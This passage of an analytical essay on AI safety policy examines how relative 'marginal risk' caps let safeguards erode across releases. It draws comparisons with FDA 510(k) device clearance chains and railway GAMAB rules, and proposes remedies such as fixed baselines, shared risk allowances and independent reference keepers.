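Williams and colleagues argue that standards could erode even if companies made all these judgements perfectly. In a race to the bottom, the least responsible developer drops its safeguards, and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Standards could also erode more slowly through what they call a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which many companies make small reductions that each look justified in isolation, and nobody monitors the total.

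OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the other developer would limit the first process but not stop it. If several companies adopted the same rule, none could let its safeguards fall below those of the company that defected, but all of them could lower theirs to just above that level, and could do so again each time that company weakened its safeguards further. The condition would not affect the slower process, in which safeguards stay the same while models become more capable.

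One company's policy can also lead another to weaken its safeguards. Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below its most serious threshold. If Meta releases a model with light safeguards because it expects a large benefit, another company may treat that model as a reason to lower its own safeguards, even if its product offers no comparable benefit.

The law may be less favourable to companies than the argument suggests. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would hold all five liable. A company that recognised a danger, introduced a safeguard and later removed it would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

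### Hip implants

US medical device regulation has relied on a moving reference for decades. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed, known as the predicate. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the system.

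*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces such a chain for the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Surgeons had largely abandoned the early metal-on-metal designs among them, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the hip without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled the ASR implants in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one in eight needed replacement within five years. By then, about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one.

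Later studies looked for the same pattern across many devices. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) examined 127 devices that had undergone the FDA's most serious class of recall and whose predicates they could identify. About 44% had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same class. The recalled devices were roughly six times as likely to have done so as similar devices without such a recall. Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) studied about 35,000 cleared devices and also found more recalls among those whose predicates had outstanding recalls. Neither study proves that the predicates caused the failures, since some types of device are riskier than others. But clearance by comparison evidently did not prevent problems from recurring along the chain.

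AI comparisons share the feature that made this possible. Each approval establishes only that a product resembles an earlier one, but later developers may treat it as evidence that the product is safe. Differences that look harmless at each step can add up to a large one over the chain. The risks from AI also differ from those of implants. A faulty implant mostly harms the patient who receives it, while a dangerous model can help someone harm thousands of people who never used it. Registries can count implant failures and prompt a recall, but the harm from a model may come in a single event with no earlier failures to count. A recall also stops surgeons from implanting more of a faulty device, whereas an open-weight model remains in circulation.

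Some of these differences make the drift worse in AI. A device manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that its product is as safe as the predicate, so any loosening is accidental. An AI company usually judges its own comparison, and a rule that allows a score a few points above the reference model's permits an increase at every step by design.

### Railways

A moving reference can tighten a cap as well as loosen it. GAMAB, the railway principle described at the start, uses a moving reference, and Williams and colleagues cite it as an example of marginal risk in an established industry. It has not produced the same drift, mainly because its tolerance is zero and railway engineering tends to improve. If each new system is 5% safer than the last, the tenth has about 60% of the original risk, and each improvement raises the standard for later systems.

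As AI models become more capable, their dangerous capabilities usually grow too, whereas a new train does not become more hazardous by being better at its job. A zero-tolerance rule for dangerous capabilities would stop the drift, but it would also stop most releases that advance biology or cybersecurity. Applying zero tolerance to the strength of safeguards would be closer to the railway case, since each model would have to resist misuse at least as well as its predecessor, and better techniques would raise the standard over time. This still would not cap the total risk, because a more capable model does more damage each time a safeguard fails.

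The EU's common method for assessing railway risk requires a reference system to have proved acceptably safe in use and to still qualify for approval today. The US 510(k) procedure for clearing medical devices doesn't have the second requirement, so a device that would fail a modern assessment can still serve as the reference for new ones.

The dangers of biological research are closer in type to those of AI. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low, while a new pathogen raises new risks. But those laboratories work under strict oversight that AI developers do not face.

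### The case for a moving baseline

A moving baseline is used to estimate a safeguard's effect given the tools people currently have. Suppose a company's filters block a tenth of biologists' legitimate questions, and anyone can download an equally capable model without filters. If every would-be attacker uses the downloaded model, the filters hinder biologists and prevent no attacks. The filters would still seem worth keeping if they were judged against the tools available in 2021.

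A dated baseline also becomes harder to reconstruct. Researchers can block chatbots during a trial, but they cannot recruit people who have never learned from one. By the 2030s, novices may know more biology because AI taught them, or be worse at finding and reading papers because they have rarely had to. The reconstructed baseline could therefore be too high or too low, and researchers would have no group from 2021 to compare it with.

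Critics of marginal risk reply that people rarely accept this reasoning elsewhere. One asks readers to imagine a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Finding a second laboratory that is equally careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. The example is persuasive, but a proper marginal analysis would reach the same conclusion. If the two risks are independent, the chance of a pandemic within a year is about 11% with one laboratory and 21% with both, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first. Marginal reasoning excuses a dangerous actor only when the harm would probably happen anyway, either because attackers can switch products or because one failure would destroy whatever a second would have destroyed.

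Suppose three developers rely on the same technique, which has an 80% chance of failing catastrophically, and it fails either for all of them or for none. Each developer then adds no risk beyond what the other two already create. All three would pass any relative cap, yet the total risk would still be 80%. The estimate that each developer must contribute a fair share of the total assumes that the risks are small and roughly independent.

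The same critic also objects that a company can get any increase approved by taking smaller steps, and that the permitted rate of increase multiplies with the number of companies. The critic adds that the concept undermines cooperation, since the sensible course is for all developers to agree not to build systems whose risks are unacceptable.

One respondent argues that the criticism doesn't apply to developers, because they justify their work by claiming to improve the odds of a good future, not by pointing to a small marginal risk. The critic answers that the objection is to institutions adopting marginal risk as a rule, whatever motivates individuals. Anthropic's current policy supports both positions. Its main justification is the contribution a careful developer can make, but it also sets out a formal procedure for arguments about marginal risk.

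The critic also points out that if a project carried an enormous risk of killing everyone, its own developers would not want to go ahead, even if nobody else were restrained. Developers would then face an assurance problem, in which each would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same, and a credible promise to match their restraint would help. If developers instead believe the risk is modest and the reward for winning is large, each has a reason to continue even when the others stop, and only enforcement will hold them back. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures suits the first situation much better than the second.

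A company that cannot influence the others can reasonably use a moving baseline for a single decision. But a moving baseline fails as a rule for the whole industry, because each company's conduct is then part of the baseline that the others take as given.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to fix the date of the reference, which in the opening example stops the third release. The cap also has to specify whether the reference includes the AI available at that date. Alaga and Chen give 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline, but in its threshold for novel biological weapons, Anthropic describes the comparison as a world with "only the best AI models as of 2023", which is a post-AI baseline frozen at that year. A cap relative to human ability likewise has to specify whether the people in the comparison use AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in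 November 2026, OpenAI argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If "people" includes people who use AI, their ability rises with every new model, and so does the limit.

A fixed baseline can also become less useful, because some of the safeguards it requires may no longer prevent much once every leading model exceeds it. A rule could let the reference change, but only to a model that has been fully assessed in absolute terms, so that no model becomes a reference merely because it resembled the previous one. The EU Code requires newer reference models to have completed its full risk assessment, which comes close to such a rule if regulators do not count assessments shortened by an earlier comparison.

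Another option is a cumulative allowance that all releases share. With an allowance of 5 points, the first two releases in the example use 4, and the third exceeds the remaining 1. For a single developer, this works just like a fixed baseline. With several developers, the allowance has to cover the whole industry, because ten companies with 5 points each could add 50 between them. Somebody would then have to divide it, and giving it out in order of release would reward the fastest company, while dividing it equally would give a reckless company as much as a careful one. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a related risk budget, with limits on the risk that each component of a single AI system contributes and continual estimates of that risk from the system's behaviour. This budget would need extending to cover successive releases from different companies.

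Measurement error grows when an auditor adds up several comparisons. In the earlier 400-question example, one paired comparison was uncertain by about 2.6 points in either direction. The total of ten such comparisons, each made with fresh questions, would be uncertain by about 8 points, more than the whole allowance. Comparing the latest model directly with the original reference avoids most of this growth, as long as the test is neither too easy for the new model nor too hard for the old one.

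Developers could also report results against both baselines. In the worked example from the start, the report would give an increase of 2 points over the market and 10 points over no AI. A small increase over the market suggests that withholding this model would achieve little on its own, while a large increase over no AI suggests that the industry as a whole needs stronger safeguards or regulation. Reporting both increases would reveal drift, though it wouldn't prevent it. Companies could start at once, with little extra work except in trials with people, which would need an additional control group.

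*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight models with existing tools and proprietary models, but notes that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model could cause later. It recommends that developers retest a model after any material change to its training, the tools it can use or how they release it. It also proposes the most intensive checks for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models. As closed models improve, an open-weight model of a given ability would face less scrutiny under this proposal, so the proposal would need a fixed baseline as well as the moving one.

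All of these remedies work better if someone other than the developer keeps the reference. An independent keeper could choose the date, store the reference model, approve any change to the definition and publish the running total. If it had confidential access to several companies' systems, it could also check whether a competitor's safeguards are really weaker, which no company can easily do alone. Anthropic requires approval by its board and trust, which adds a second judgement, but both bodies are part of its own governance. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

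The keeper would need authority over existing models as well as new releases. When a predicate hip implant failed, the devices cleared by comparison with it did not automatically lose their clearance. If an AI regulator found that a reference model was dangerous, it would have to re-examine every model approved against it, so it would need a record of the reference used for each approval. It could then demand stronger safeguards for hosted models, but for open-weight models it could only stop their successors from using the same reference.
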